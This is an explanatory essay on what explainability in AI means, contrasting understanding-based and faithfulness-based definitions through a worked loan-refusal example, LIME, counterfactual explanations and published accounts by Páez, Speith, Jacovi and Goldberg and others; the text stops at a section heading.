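# What explainability in AI means: definitions based on understanding, faithfulness and other properties

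## What it means to explain a decision made by an AI system

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that develops ways to tell people how an AI system behaves and why it produces its outputs. Lenders use AI systems to score applications, hospitals use them to read scans, and some courts consult software that estimates the risk of reoffending. A person who gets a bad result from such a system usually wants to know why, as do the engineers who repair it and the auditors who check it. A system is explainable, roughly, if someone can explain its decisions. Researchers agree on this rough definition but disagree about who must be able to follow the explanation and how accurate it must be.

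AI existed before its decisions became difficult to explain. In the early 1970s MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing blood infections, used hand-written rules. It could list the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis, whereas a system that learns from data has no such list.

### Why a trained network can be opaque to its makers

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a signal if the sum is high enough. For a loan application, the first layer receives figures such as income and debt, the middle layers process them, and the last layer produces a single number. The weights are set by a training program rather than a person. The program adjusts them whenever the network gets an example wrong, until errors become rare.

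The engineers can therefore print every weight in the network and, given enough time, repeat every multiplication by hand, but they still cannot tell from this why the network made its decision. The effect of one weight depends on a huge number of others, and large networks have hundreds of billions of connections. A unit also may not represent anything a person would recognise, such as a steady job. Even when researchers work out which pattern a unit responds to, people may have no word for it.

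Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), separated three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, as when a company keeps its code as a trade secret, which the makers of some sentencing software do. The second is lack of expertise, since people who cannot read code cannot understand it even when it is published. The third is complexity, which makes a system hard to understand even for experts. A system whose reasons are hidden from people for any of these causes is a black box.

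The causes of opacity need different remedies. Disclosure ends secrecy, and a specialist can explain a system to someone without training, but publishing a large network's weights does not make it less complex. Opacity also depends on who faces the system, and the glossary in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) defines it relative to the developer, the domain expert or the lay user. The largest models are currently opaque to all three. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have no known version that is readable by design.

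### A refused loan

An invented example helps compare kinds of explanation. A lender's model gives each application a refusal score between 0 and 1 and refuses any that score above 0.5. One applicant has a short credit history, high debt and a low income. Her score is 0.90, so the model refuses her. An investigator then submits copies of her application with one or more of these drawbacks replaced by favourable values, and records each score.

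| Drawbacks that remain | Refusal score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | Approved |
| Short history | 0.60 | Refused |
| High debt | 0.40 | Approved |
| Low income | 0.20 | Approved |
| Short history and high debt | 0.65 | Refused |
| Short history and low income | 0.60 | Refused |
| High debt and low income | 0.85 | Refused |
| All three | 0.90 | Refused |

The effect of each drawback on the model's score depends on which others are present. Low income alone leaves the score at 0.20, the same as with no drawbacks, and high debt alone raises it by 0.20, but together they raise it by 0.65. A short history is the only drawback that is enough for a refusal by itself.

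A table listing a model's decision for every combination of three drawbacks, each present or absent, has eight rows, which anyone can take in. With thirty drawbacks, the table would have more than a billion rows. A complete and accurate record of a model's behaviour can therefore be useless to the person who asked for it, and most explanation methods leave out part of the record to produce something a person can use.

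### Four kinds of explanation

The lender could avoid the problem by using a model simple enough to read directly. For example, the model might refuse anyone with two or more drawbacks. This rule explains the decision, and the applicant can check it by counting. It also matches the black box in seven of the eight rows, differing only for the person whose sole drawback is a short history. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who prefer such "glass-box" models where feasible, describe them as having explicit decision logic on a human scale. A model's scale matters as much as its type. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, pointed out that nobody can be expected to follow a prediction based on hundreds or thousands of features, even if they can inspect every weight. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, likewise questioned the common assertion that linear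 models, which just add up weighted inputs, are interpretable and deep neural networks are not.

If the lender keeps its black box, a separate method has to explain the output afterwards, which makes the explanation post hoc. One common method builds a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the black box. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, builds a surrogate for one decision at a time. It first describes the input in terms a person can recognise, such as the words in a message or the patches of an image. It then perturbs the input, switching some of those components off at random to make many variants, and queries the black box for its output on each one. LIME then fits a simple model, usually a linear one with a cap on the number of features, to these outputs, giving more weight to variants that resemble the original. It looks for the simple model g that minimises the sum of π(z)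 × (f(z) − g(z))², where z runs over the variants, f(z) is the black box's output and π(z) is the weight for closeness to the original. The result is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its influence on the output.

The loan example is small enough to fit a linear model to all eight rows. Suppose a variant's weight halves for each drawback it lacks. The best-fitting linear model then starts from 0.19 and adds 0.31 for high debt, 0.21 for short history and 0.21 for low income. The applicant would learn that debt mattered most and that the other two drawbacks counted equally. If all eight rows have the same weight, the figures become 0.30 for debt, 0.275 for history and 0.175 for income, so history now counts for much more than income even though the lender's model hasn't changed. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that LIME depends on this choice of weighting,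 or neighbourhood, and that nobody has spelled out which aspect of the explanation it controls. Both surrogates also get one row wrong, because they approve the applicant whose only drawback is a short history. Ribeiro and colleagues had acknowledged that where a black box is strongly non-linear even close to the case at hand, there may be no faithful linear explanation, meaning none that accurately represents what the system did. They suggested estimating the faithfulness and showing the estimate to the user.

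A counterfactual explanation identifies changes to the input that would have changed the decision. The standard example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), in which an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have received the loan with £45,000. In their account, the ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, and so describes the "closest possible world" in which the result is different. For the applicant in the table, no single change is enough. Lower debt and a longer history would bring her score down to 0.20, and a higher income and a longer history would bring it to 0.40. Lower debt and a higher income would leave her at 0.60, still refused. Her credit history therefore appears in both of the smallest counterfactuals, although the first surrogate ranked it below debt. These explanations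 don't contradict each other, because the surrogate estimates average influence on the score near her case, while the counterfactuals show what would bring the score under 0.5. Wachter and colleagues expected several counterfactuals to be more helpful than one in many situations. They valued counterfactuals for helping people act, which in their view does not require knowing how the algorithm works inside.

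A language model can also write a self-explanation, an account of its own answer. If the scores in the table had come from such a model, a clerk could ask why it refused the applicant and receive a fluent paragraph about high debt and low income. The model produces that paragraph as it produces any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the computation behind the refusal. The clerk cannot tell from the wording whether it does, but could find a mismatch by checking the scores, since an applicant with low debt and a good income would still be refused for her short history. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that generative models' explanations can sound coherent and still misreport what the model does. The same doubt applies to a "chain of thought", the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, and researchers have proposed several incompatible notions of faithfulness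 for it.

### Cause, justification and comprehension

Someone who asks "Why was I refused?" may want to know what caused the output, meaning which features of her application led to 0.90 and through which model. The table shows this fairly well for the three drawbacks. She may instead want to know whether the refusal was right. She then needs a justification, sometimes called a normative explanation, which gives reasons why a lender should turn down someone in her position.

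A full account of what caused a decision can fail to show whether the decision was justified. Suppose a loan applicant has a short credit history because she moved to the country two years ago. Whether a lender may hold that against her depends on fairness, the law and the actual risk of default, and more detail about the model's weights will not settle the question.

An AI system can also produce correct outputs for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and labeled 94% of unseen examples correctly. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Accuracy alone would not have shown that the classifier depended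 on this accident of the data.

The two kinds of explanation depend on each other in one respect, because a justification for this particular refusal has to cite what actually caused it. A lender can reasonably write "Your income was too low", but giving that as the whole reason would mislead the applicant, since a higher income alone would have left her score at 0.65 and she would still have been refused.

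The recipient of an explanation may be a developer, a user, an auditor or the applicant, and an explanation that one of them can follow may confuse another. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, give the example of a doctor, who explains a diagnosis to a patient through a few high-level findings but can sketch for a colleague the technical route from symptoms and test results to the conclusion. They add that a complete explanation may not even be desirable, since a doctor may reasonably simplify or work with a patient's partly mistaken ideas. Accounts of explainability disagree about, among other things, how far an explainer can do this before the recipient no longer understands what is being explained.

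### A vocabulary without agreed meanings

The terms "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" overlap, and writers who distinguish them define them differently. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US government's standards agency, ties explainability to "how" a system reached a decision and interpretability to "why". *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reverses this, tying interpretability to "how" and explainability to "why".

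In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) criticize the "interchangeable misuse" of "interpretability" and "explainability", and they draw the line between them differently. They treat interpretability as passive, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer as it stands, and explainability as active, covering anything a model does to clarify its workings. By these definitions, the lender's points rule is interpretable, and LIME is an attempt to make a black box explainable.

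Practitioners also differ in how they use these terms. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 experts in language technology from industry and universities. Seven treated explainability and interpretability as interchangeable. Still, ten linked explainability to a model's outputs, regardless of what happens inside it, and ten linked interpretability to its inner workings. The sample is small, but published sources show similar disagreement. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) notes that expert witnesses to a House of Lords review of AI in 2017 used widely varying terminology. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds some authors separating the terms and others using them as synonyms.

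Some specialists have responded by introducing more terms. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), which deals with software for analysing tissue samples, defines seven related terms. It distinguishes justifiability and contestability from explainability, so there is a separate term for whether a decision was right.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an explanation, so clearer vocabulary would not fully solve the problem. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to survey 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% proposed a new method and only 11% formally defined what such methods should achieve. They checked the language model's answers against only 25 hand-marked samples and found 88% agreement, but errors of that size are far too small to account for the gap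 between the two figures.

People who say what an explanation should achieve disagree. One account holds that a system is explainable to someone when it comes with an explanation that enables that person to understand why it made its decision. A rival account requires faithfulness, meaning that an explanation must describe the system accurately, however clear or convincing people find it. Some go further and define explanation without reference to an audience, so that certain facts explain a decision even if nobody ever understands them. Others require several properties, such as accuracy and comprehensibility, and hold that how much of each is enough depends on the explanation's purpose. Sceptics doubt that any single definition can cover everything people now mean by "explanation".

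## Explainability as what recipients can understand

People ask for an explanation when they do not understand something. If a loan applicant asks why she was refused and the lender's answer does not help her understand, she has not received what she asked for, even if the answer is entirely true. Supporters of an understanding-based definition conclude that the purpose of an explanation is to enable someone to understand.

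Khalili (2023), in *Against the opacity, and for a qualitative understanding, of artificially intelligent technologies*, treats understandability as more fundamental than transparency, interpretability or explainability. He argues that a box is not really transparent if people can see inside it but cannot make sense of the contents. In his view, interpreting something means spelling out an understanding of it in more detail, and explanation techniques are desirable because they help people understand.

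Many working definitions already tie explainability to people's understanding. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) collects several that describe explainable AI as an effort to make AI systems more understandable to people. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four definitions of "explanation" from software engineering. Under the strictest, information counts as an explanation only if it makes any representative of a target group understand the matter in question. Another requires only that the information contribute to someone's understanding. Leue and colleagues prefer the weaker definition because explaining usually takes several exchanges, so no single message has to produce full understanding.

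Researchers agree that explanations should produce understanding, but they do not agree on what understanding is. According to *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023), they still know little about how to conceptualise it. A definition of explainability based on understanding therefore also has to define understanding.

### Three definitions and a condition for understanding

The most explicit version of the account gives "interpretable" and "transparent" the same definition. Each term applies to a model, relative to a person, if and only if that person can understand the model to a sufficient degree. A model is explainable to a person if and only if it comes with an explanation method whose output enables that person to understand why the system made its decision.

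Interpretability and transparency therefore concern the model itself, while explainability concerns what accompanies it. The lender's points rule is interpretable to anyone who can count the points. Its black box is not interpretable to the applicant, but it is explainable to her if the lender supplies something she can follow, such as a counterfactual. Because the definition uses the words "in a position to", the system is still explainable to her even if she throws the lender's letter away unread.

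The account adds that grasping an explanation of an event is sufficient for understanding why it happened. An explanation consists of information about the causal patterns behind the event. A person grasps the explanation if she accepts it and can use and manipulate the information in it. A causal pattern is a regularity that an investigator could reveal in an experiment by changing one factor, holding the others fixed, and seeing the result change across a range of cases. The pattern may have exceptions and may hold only within limits.

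The lender's scores contain a pattern of this kind. Low income raises the score only when debt is high, by 0.45 for someone with a long credit history and 0.25 for someone with a short one. An applicant who accepts this and can use it will work out that once she has paid off her debts, her income will no longer affect her score. If she can only repeat that the model considers "debt and income", she has not grasped the pattern. Meeting the condition is sufficient for understanding the decision but not necessary, so an applicant who fails it might still understand the decision in some other way.

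Understanding requires being able to use information, as well as having been told it. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes a man who has often heard that greenhouse gases cause global warming. The man knows why the earth is warming but does not understand why, because he cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883.

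Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge, but they largely agree that it comes in degrees. A layperson who has learned about rising temperatures and drought partly understands why wildfires have become more frequent, and a climate scientist understands it better. Philosophers also agree that understanding is more than a feeling. People can feel a sudden sense of insight when they are mistaken, so a person's claim to understand something is not enough to show that she does.

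Most of them also hold that an explanation can give understanding even if it is partly false. Students who learn Newton's mechanics come to understand why objects fall, although the theory is strictly false. Some defenders of surrogate models rely on this view, but according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), researchers have not agreed on whether untrue explanations can give understanding of AI systems.

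### Páez: understanding comes first

Páez argues that methods for explaining AI models have no well-defined goal unless researchers know what it means for a person to understand a model. This reverses the order proposed by some influential philosophers of science, who treated understanding as a psychological by-product of explanation. They thought a theory of explanation came first and left any remaining questions about understanding to psychologists. Páez also argues separately that black boxes cannot be given explanations of the traditional scientific kind.

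If explainability is defined by what recipients can understand, they can reach that understanding without a stated explanation. An orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, can show why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky better than a paragraph can, and a viewer may understand this without being able to put it into words. Someone who adjusts a machine's lever and watches the effects begins to learn how the machine works. An underground map distorts distances and the positions of tunnels, but passengers can use it if it has the right lines, stations and intersections. Similarly, a lender could let applicants adjust on-screen sliders for debt, income and credit history and watch the score change.

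Páez holds that understanding requires counterfactual thinking, and he regards the ability to bring a system into a desired new state as a sign of understanding. In his view, real counterfactual thinking draws on knowledge of how the model works, so nobody can understand a decision without understanding the model to some degree. He thinks moving sliders is not enough, because it only shows a person that certain changes went with certain scores, which is a weak basis for judging new cases.

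He supports this with a distinction from psychology between functional and mechanistic understanding. Someone can understand an alarm clock functionally, knowing that it beeps because its owner set it to wake her, or mechanistically, knowing that it beeps because a circuit has closed. A functional understanding of the lender's model would cover its purpose and which inputs go with which outputs. Páez thinks that settling for this means trusting the black box like an oracle. Patterns in past data may not hold in future data, so people need some grasp of how the model works to be confident that it has captured the right ones.

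The choice of explanation therefore depends partly on who will use it. Páez considers a simplified model appropriate only if it fits the black box well enough, comes with sufficient information about its limitations, and makes sense to its intended user. A doctor or parole officer who uses an AI system will not acquire a computer scientist's expertise, and may have only minutes to spare. Páez found that none of the methods in a large 2018 survey came with a real experiment on how long people take to understand the simplified model.

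In his later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez (2024) argues for speaking of "understandable AI" and measures understanding more practically, by a person's success in using a system and drawing correct inferences from it. Success in use alone would be easy to meet, since a clerk can type in applications and read off scores from a lender's model every day without knowing why anyone is refused. Drawing correct inferences is harder, because the clerk would also have to work out, for instance, how a higher income would affect the score of an applicant with low debt.

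### Sokol and Flach: insight plus reasoning

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define explainability as "insights that lead to understanding". They write this as an equation in which explainability is reasoning applied to transparent information about a model, given the recipient's background knowledge. If any of these three parts is missing, the recipient may see the information without understanding it.

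Their main example is a decision tree, a model that reaches a decision through a series of questions, with a different branch for each answer. An applicant who can read a small tree and understands its questions can trace her own path to the refusal. A very large tree is just as open to inspection, but most people could not reason their way through it, so it is transparent without being explainable. A program can make it explainable again by taking over some of the reasoning. It searches for a neighbouring branch that ends in a different decision and reports what separates the two, such as a lower level of debt.

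Background knowledge matters even for models that are supposed to be easy to read. Sokol and Flach cite a study in which drawings of decision trees misled people without technical training, who assumed the question at the top was the most important. They also treat opacity as a matter of degree. For example, someone who knows only that a switch turns on a lamp can operate the lamp, but someone who knows that the switch closes an electrical circuit can apply that knowledge to many other devices.

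When a program does the reasoning, the recipient may end up with only a conclusion. The applicant may learn that lower debt would have changed the outcome in her case without learning how the model treats anyone else. Sokol and Flach distinguish understanding from recall, noting that a student who memorises a textbook may pass an exam but fail to solve a related problem. They propose to check for understanding with "questioning dialogues", in which the machine asks the recipient questions about what it has explained.

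### Six abilities and how to test them

In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose treating understanding as a set of abilities. They reviewed work in philosophy, psychology, education, AI and human factors research, and found that all these fields use abilities to describe or measure understanding. They sorted the abilities into six clusters, which the table applies to the lender's model.

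| Ability | What it involves | What a tester could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Seeing what a piece of information refers to | The applicant says what the 0.90 in her letter means |
| Assessing | Judging whether an output or another aspect of the system is inadequate | An auditor reads a set of refusals with the features behind them and picks out those that rest on something the lender may not consider |
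| Predicting | Anticipating what the system will do with a given input | The auditor sees new applications without their scores and says which ones the model will refuse |
| Intervening | Finding a way to bring about a chosen result | The applicant says which changes to her finances would get her approved |
| Explaining | Giving causes, or describing how the parts work together | The auditor says in her own words why high debt and low income lead to a refusal together but not separately |
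| Designing | Specifying the parts of a system and how they meet its requirements | An auditor with technical training specifies a scoring model that stays within set limits on error and unfairness, and says what each part does |

Recognising matters, although it looks trivial and most studies take it for granted. An applicant who mistakes 0.90 for a 90% chance of approval will misread everything that follows. Assessing sometimes requires little more than recognising and common sense, as when a system gives a photograph an absurd label. In less obvious cases, such as suspected unfairness, the person may need information about how the system reached its output.

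A person predicting a score works forward from the application, and long experience of the system may be enough for this. Intervening means working back from the desired result to the changes that would produce it, so a person usually has to know which factors matter. For the applicant, the right changes are a longer credit history and either lower debt or a higher income.

Both tests can expose a faulty explanation as well as a confused recipient. If people are given the linear surrogate, an auditor who relies on it will wrongly predict approval for someone whose only drawback is a short history. The applicant, having read that debt matters most, may propose only to pay off her debts, which would leave her at 0.60 and still refused.

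Speith and colleagues rank explaining and intervening equally, because explaining requires a person to put what she knows into words, while intervening may require technical skill that an explainer lacks. They rank designing highest. Training a neural network does not count as designing in their sense, because the trainer does not specify how the network works. They know of no study that has tested participants' ability to design, although developers use this ability whenever they build a model that people can read.

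The clusters are ordered by how demanding the abilities tend to be, but there are exceptions. An engineer who knows nothing about lending might be able to explain the lender's model in full but not assess whether a refusal was reasonable. Speith and colleagues argue that an explanation should produce whichever ability the recipient's purpose requires, which is not always the most demanding one. They illustrate this with a hiring system. A rejected candidate who suspects discrimination needs to assess whether a protected attribute, such as her ethnicity, influenced the result. An auditor who vouches for the whole system must also be able to predict whether it will continue to treat groups fairly. If the system turns out to be unfair, a developer must be able to intervene.

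Critics object that abilities and understanding do not always go together. A person may understand a decision but lack the words to explain it. Another may repeat an explanation without following it, or guess correctly by luck. Guessing is a serious problem when there are only two outcomes. Someone who answers "refused" every time gets five of the eight rows in the lender's table right. Speith and colleagues reply that repeating an explanation is not really explaining and that a lucky guess is not really a prediction. Testers can detect both by asking people to rephrase what they have read and to predict varied cases. They should not rely on people's own reports, which may reflect only a feeling of understanding.

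Speith and colleagues concede that a person could pass all such tests and still lack what some philosophers mean by understanding. They present their account as a useful working concept and do not claim to have captured the nature of understanding. That is probably enough for an auditor, but a definition of explainability built on these tests has the same limits.

### What the definition offers

Burrell's three causes of opacity (secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity) have little in common technically, but each leaves somebody unable to understand the system. The understanding-based account can therefore describe all three with one concept, and it provides a test of whether a remedy has worked. For instance, publishing the code makes the system explainable to the applicant only if she can then understand why she was refused.

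The account also explains why no single standard suits everyone. Khalili argues that users of an AI system need a qualitative understanding of it, and he adapts a criterion from the philosopher of science Henk de Regt. De Regt holds that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Meteorologists, for example, use a simplified picture of the atmosphere to make sense of computer forecasts whose calculations are hard to follow.

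Khalili's parallel example for AI is a job applicant who knows which parts of her CV raise or lower her chances, and whether the system selects fairly, but nothing about the computation. Developers may need more technical explanations. The approach makes reasonable demands on ordinary people, but a qualitative explanation can leave out what matters. The loan applicant can be told, accurately, that lower debt improves her chances without learning that she would still be refused if only her debt were lower.

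Understanding also connects technical explanation with justification. A justification must cite the actual cause of the refusal, and the applicant must be able to understand it. An explanation method that lets her understand the decision helps meet both requirements, though it may also show that no good justification exists.

Finally, the account lets researchers compare two explanation methods by giving each to a similar group of people and measuring which group predicts, assesses or intervenes better. Without a view of what explanations are for, researchers could still measure how closely a surrogate matches a black box, but not whether the match helped anyone.

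### Explainable to whom, and how well?

If explainability depends on the recipient, the same system can be explainable to a developer but not to an applicant. A lender then cannot simply call its model explainable, and a regulator cannot simply require it to be. Defenders of this definition can reply that "explainable", like "affordable", has to be tied to particular people. Whether a house is affordable depends on the buyer as well as the house, but it is still a fact that one buyer can afford it and another cannot. A rule can likewise specify to whom a model must be explainable.

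Naming each recipient would be impractical for a lender with a million customers. Leue and colleagues adopt a solution from earlier work in software engineering and write explanations for a representative of a target group, someone with the group's typical background knowledge and capacity to process information. This makes the standard general enough to build into a product, but it disadvantages people who are not typical, such as an applicant who reads the explanation in her third language. Even a typical recipient may understand the explanation differently from how its author meant it because, as Zhong points out, the recipient reads it through a different interpretative framework.

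The definition also leaves open which group must understand the explanations, so a lender could truthfully call its model explainable because its own engineers can follow them. The understanding-based account includes developers, deployers and the people affected by decisions among the relevant stakeholders, and it gives priority to the people affected. That priority is a moral judgement about who is owed an explanation and does not follow from the concept of understanding.

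The phrase "to a sufficient degree" raises a further difficulty. Understanding comes in degrees, so the definition needs a threshold, but it does not give one. Leue and colleagues state that a representative understands something if and only if she has "one or several understanding-related abilities". Taken literally, this condition would be met by an applicant who recognises that 0.90 means a refusal but has no idea why the model refused her. They then single out two abilities, comprehending how information is presented and interpreting its content. They also require the information to be provably correct, so their final definition covers more than understanding.

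The best reply is that how much understanding is enough depends on the recipient's purpose. Speith and colleagues criticise the phrase "sufficient understanding" in a draft of the EU's AI Act because it ignores who needs to understand what, and why. Knowing the purpose often makes it clear which ability the recipient needs. For example, an applicant who wants to reapply must be able to intervene, and recognising alone won't help her.

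Specifying a purpose does not remove the problem entirely, because people can have each ability to different degrees. An auditor who uses the linear surrogate will predict the outcome correctly in seven of the eight rows. That might be enough for a general impression of the model, but it would be useless for checking how the lender treats recent immigrants, because the row she gets wrong is the one for applicants whose only drawback is a short credit history. Whoever sets the pass mark therefore has to decide which errors matter as well as how many are acceptable, because the definition of explainability does not specify either.

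### Understanding as a means to something else

People usually want to understand a lender's model for some further purpose, such as getting a loan, being treated fairly or having a system that works. In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge (2025) makes this point using biology's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. The proximate cause of a warbler flying south on a particular day is the arrival of a cold air mass, while the ultimate causes include the lack of food in winter. People who use explanation methods similarly have proximate and ultimate aims. Their proximate aim may always be to explain some aspect of a model to someone. Boge argues that their ultimate aim depends on the context in which they use the system, rather than on the individual, and may have nothing to do with explanation.

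Boge's medical example comes from a conference where the organisers asked attendees to imagine needing cancer surgery. They could choose a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death or a robot with a 2% risk, but nobody knew how the robot worked and they could ask no questions about it. All but one chose the human. Boge infers that explaining medical AI may help patients accept the more reliable method, and that the ultimate aim is to gain their consent to it or to save lives. The poll shows how strongly people can resist an opaque system, but nobody offered the attendees an explanation, so it does not show that one would have changed their minds.

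In hiring, the ultimate aim, in Boge's sense, is to establish who is responsible. If an explanation method shows a manager that a system ranked a candidate last because she is a Black woman, and he rejects her anyway, he can be held responsible for the decision. In science, the ultimate aim is to understand the world. Biologists who use a model to predict the shapes of proteins want to understand proteins, and understanding the model is useful insofar as it helps them do that. They might learn a new way to approach the subject by studying how the model makes its predictions, or build a separate theory that matches and explains those predictions.

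A defender of the understanding-based definition can accept nearly all of this. A thermometer is for measuring temperature, even though a nurse who uses one ultimately wants the patient to recover. Similarly, explainability can consist in enabling people to understand a system even if they want that understanding for another purpose. Boge's own description of the proximate aim, producing explanations suitable for understanding aspects of a model, fits the definition well. Speith and colleagues also grant that understanding is usually not a goal in itself, and they designed their clusters to show which ability serves which goal.

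Boge's argument is stronger against the assumption that a system must be explainable whenever the stakes are high. If extensive testing can establish that a surgical robot is safe, patients can benefit from it without understanding it. Whether they also need an explanation depends on what else they are owed, such as the chance to give informed consent. The ultimate aim can also help to settle how much understanding is enough. A manager who has to answer for a rejection needs to understand the reasons well enough to judge whether they are acceptable, while a biologist may need to understand only the part of a model that reveals something about proteins.

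## Explainability as accuracy about the system

Suppose the lender writes to the applicant that it refused her because she changed jobs twice last year. She understands the letter completely. But the model has no information about jobs, so if she turned down a better position to look more settled, her score would not change.

On the accuracy-based account, the lender has not explained the refusal to her, because its letter describes a model the lender does not use. The letter's clarity makes this worse by giving her no reason to ask again. An adviser could have put an accurate but overly technical explanation into plain words for her, but could not work out the real reasons for the refusal from a false letter.

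The understanding-based account also considers accuracy, and Leue and colleagues even require the information in an explanation to be provably correct. The two accounts disagree about whether accuracy or understanding comes first. Those who put accuracy first hold that an explanation must be true of the system before it matters who can follow it, and that no amount of understanding makes up for a false explanation.

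### Faithfulness and plausibility

The central distinction in this account, between faithfulness and plausibility, comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Both ideas are older, but Jacovi and Goldberg found that many researchers conflated them or did not say which one they were testing.

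An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Some developers attach a second program to a model and train it on human-written explanations to produce a sentence about each output. The program learns to write what a person would write, so its sentences tend to be plausible, but nothing in the training makes them reflect the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. The judge believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction, and this mistake can have legal consequences.

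They conclude that researchers must not measure faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is. People need the explanation because they don't know the model's reasoning, so they can only judge whether it resembles the reasoning they would expect. Comparing explanations with reasons that human annotators have marked as correct has the same flaw. When a model makes a mistake, a faithful explanation includes the bad reasoning behind it, and would therefore score poorly.

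Jacovi and Goldberg extend the warning to tests of usefulness with an invented example. A method highlights random meaningful words in a text when a model has classified it correctly, and random punctuation marks when the model has classified it incorrectly. Users trust the model when the highlights look sensible and overrule it when they don't. They therefore make better decisions than they would without the highlights, even though none of the highlights show what the model relied on.

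The example is extreme, since a method that could detect the model's errors could simply report them. But it still shows a problem with testing explanations by what people can do with them. These users can assess the model's outputs, which is one of the six abilities that Speith and colleagues count as understanding, but they have learned nothing about why the model produced them.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin prefers directly readable models to surrogates because, she argues, their explanations are more faithful, but Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that someone has to verify. Their cautionary example is attention, a set of weights inside a language model that controls how much the model draws on each word. Researchers read these weights as a built-in explanation until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on their faithfulness.

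### Accurate about the model or about the world?

Researchers generally agree that explanations should be faithful, but Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, asks what they should be faithful to. In his example, a diagnostic model unexpectedly classifies Jack, a patient without symptoms, as having a rare disease. The treatment is dangerous, so Jack and his doctor want to know why. They may be asking what in the model led to this output or what in Jack's body causes the disease.

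The answers can differ even if the model is always right. Suppose that lowering only the heart rate in Jack's record changes the model's diagnosis, which means the output depends on heart rate. But heart rate may be only a sign of an unrecorded process that causes the disease, and it may be biologically impossible for a body to have the lower heart rate along with all of Jack's other readings.

Watson uses the distinction to resolve a dispute about feature attribution. Some researchers vary each input independently of the others, as LIME does. Their critics object that this produces impossible cases, such as pregnant men when a model's inputs include both sex and pregnancy. The critics prefer to measure how much an input adds to what the other inputs already reveal. Watson thinks both methods are sound but suit different questions. An auditor who suspects that Jack's race affected his diagnosis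 should vary the inputs independently, because she wants to know what the model responds to. A scientist who trusts the model and hopes to learn about the disease should use the critics' method.

He also describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It performed very well, but it gave patients with asthma a low risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra attention lowered their death rate. The explanation "Asthma reduced this patient's risk score" is faithful to the model but would badly mislead anyone who took it as medical advice. A hospital would need this explanation before letting the model decide who can wait, though a doctor might well have rejected it as implausible.

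An explanation of why a model made a decision should describe the model. If a lender's model refused an applicant partly because of her short credit history, the explanation should include that reason, whether or not people with short histories default more often.

### Testing without a list of true reasons

Nobody has a list of a large model's real reasons to check explanations against, so researchers test for things that should be true if an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind these tests.

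Some tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a surrogate that decides differently from the black box is unfaithful, and its score is the share of cases in which the two agree. The lender's points rule scores seven out of eight. For explanations that make no predictions themselves, researchers can similarly measure simulatability by asking people to predict the model's output from the explanation. The assumption is doubtful, because a program that looked up the eight refusal scores in a stored table would match the lender's network on every application without doing any of the same calculations.

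Tests of stability assume that a model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs reached those outputs in similar ways, so the explanations should be similar too. These tests can expose a bad explanation method, but passing them does not show that a method is good, because the most stable explanation is one that stays the same for every input, as Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues observed in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019).

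Other tests assume that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. A researcher can then erase the parts that an explanation names and see whether the output changes. The second assumption is false for the lender's model, because the effect of low income depends on debt.

Every explanation simplifies, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that critics will always find some input on which an explanation departs from the model. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is instead. A method might be faithful enough for one task but not for another, or only for some kinds of input. A lender that used the points rule to explain decisions could tell people which applicants the rule gets wrong.

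### Three measures applied to the refused loan

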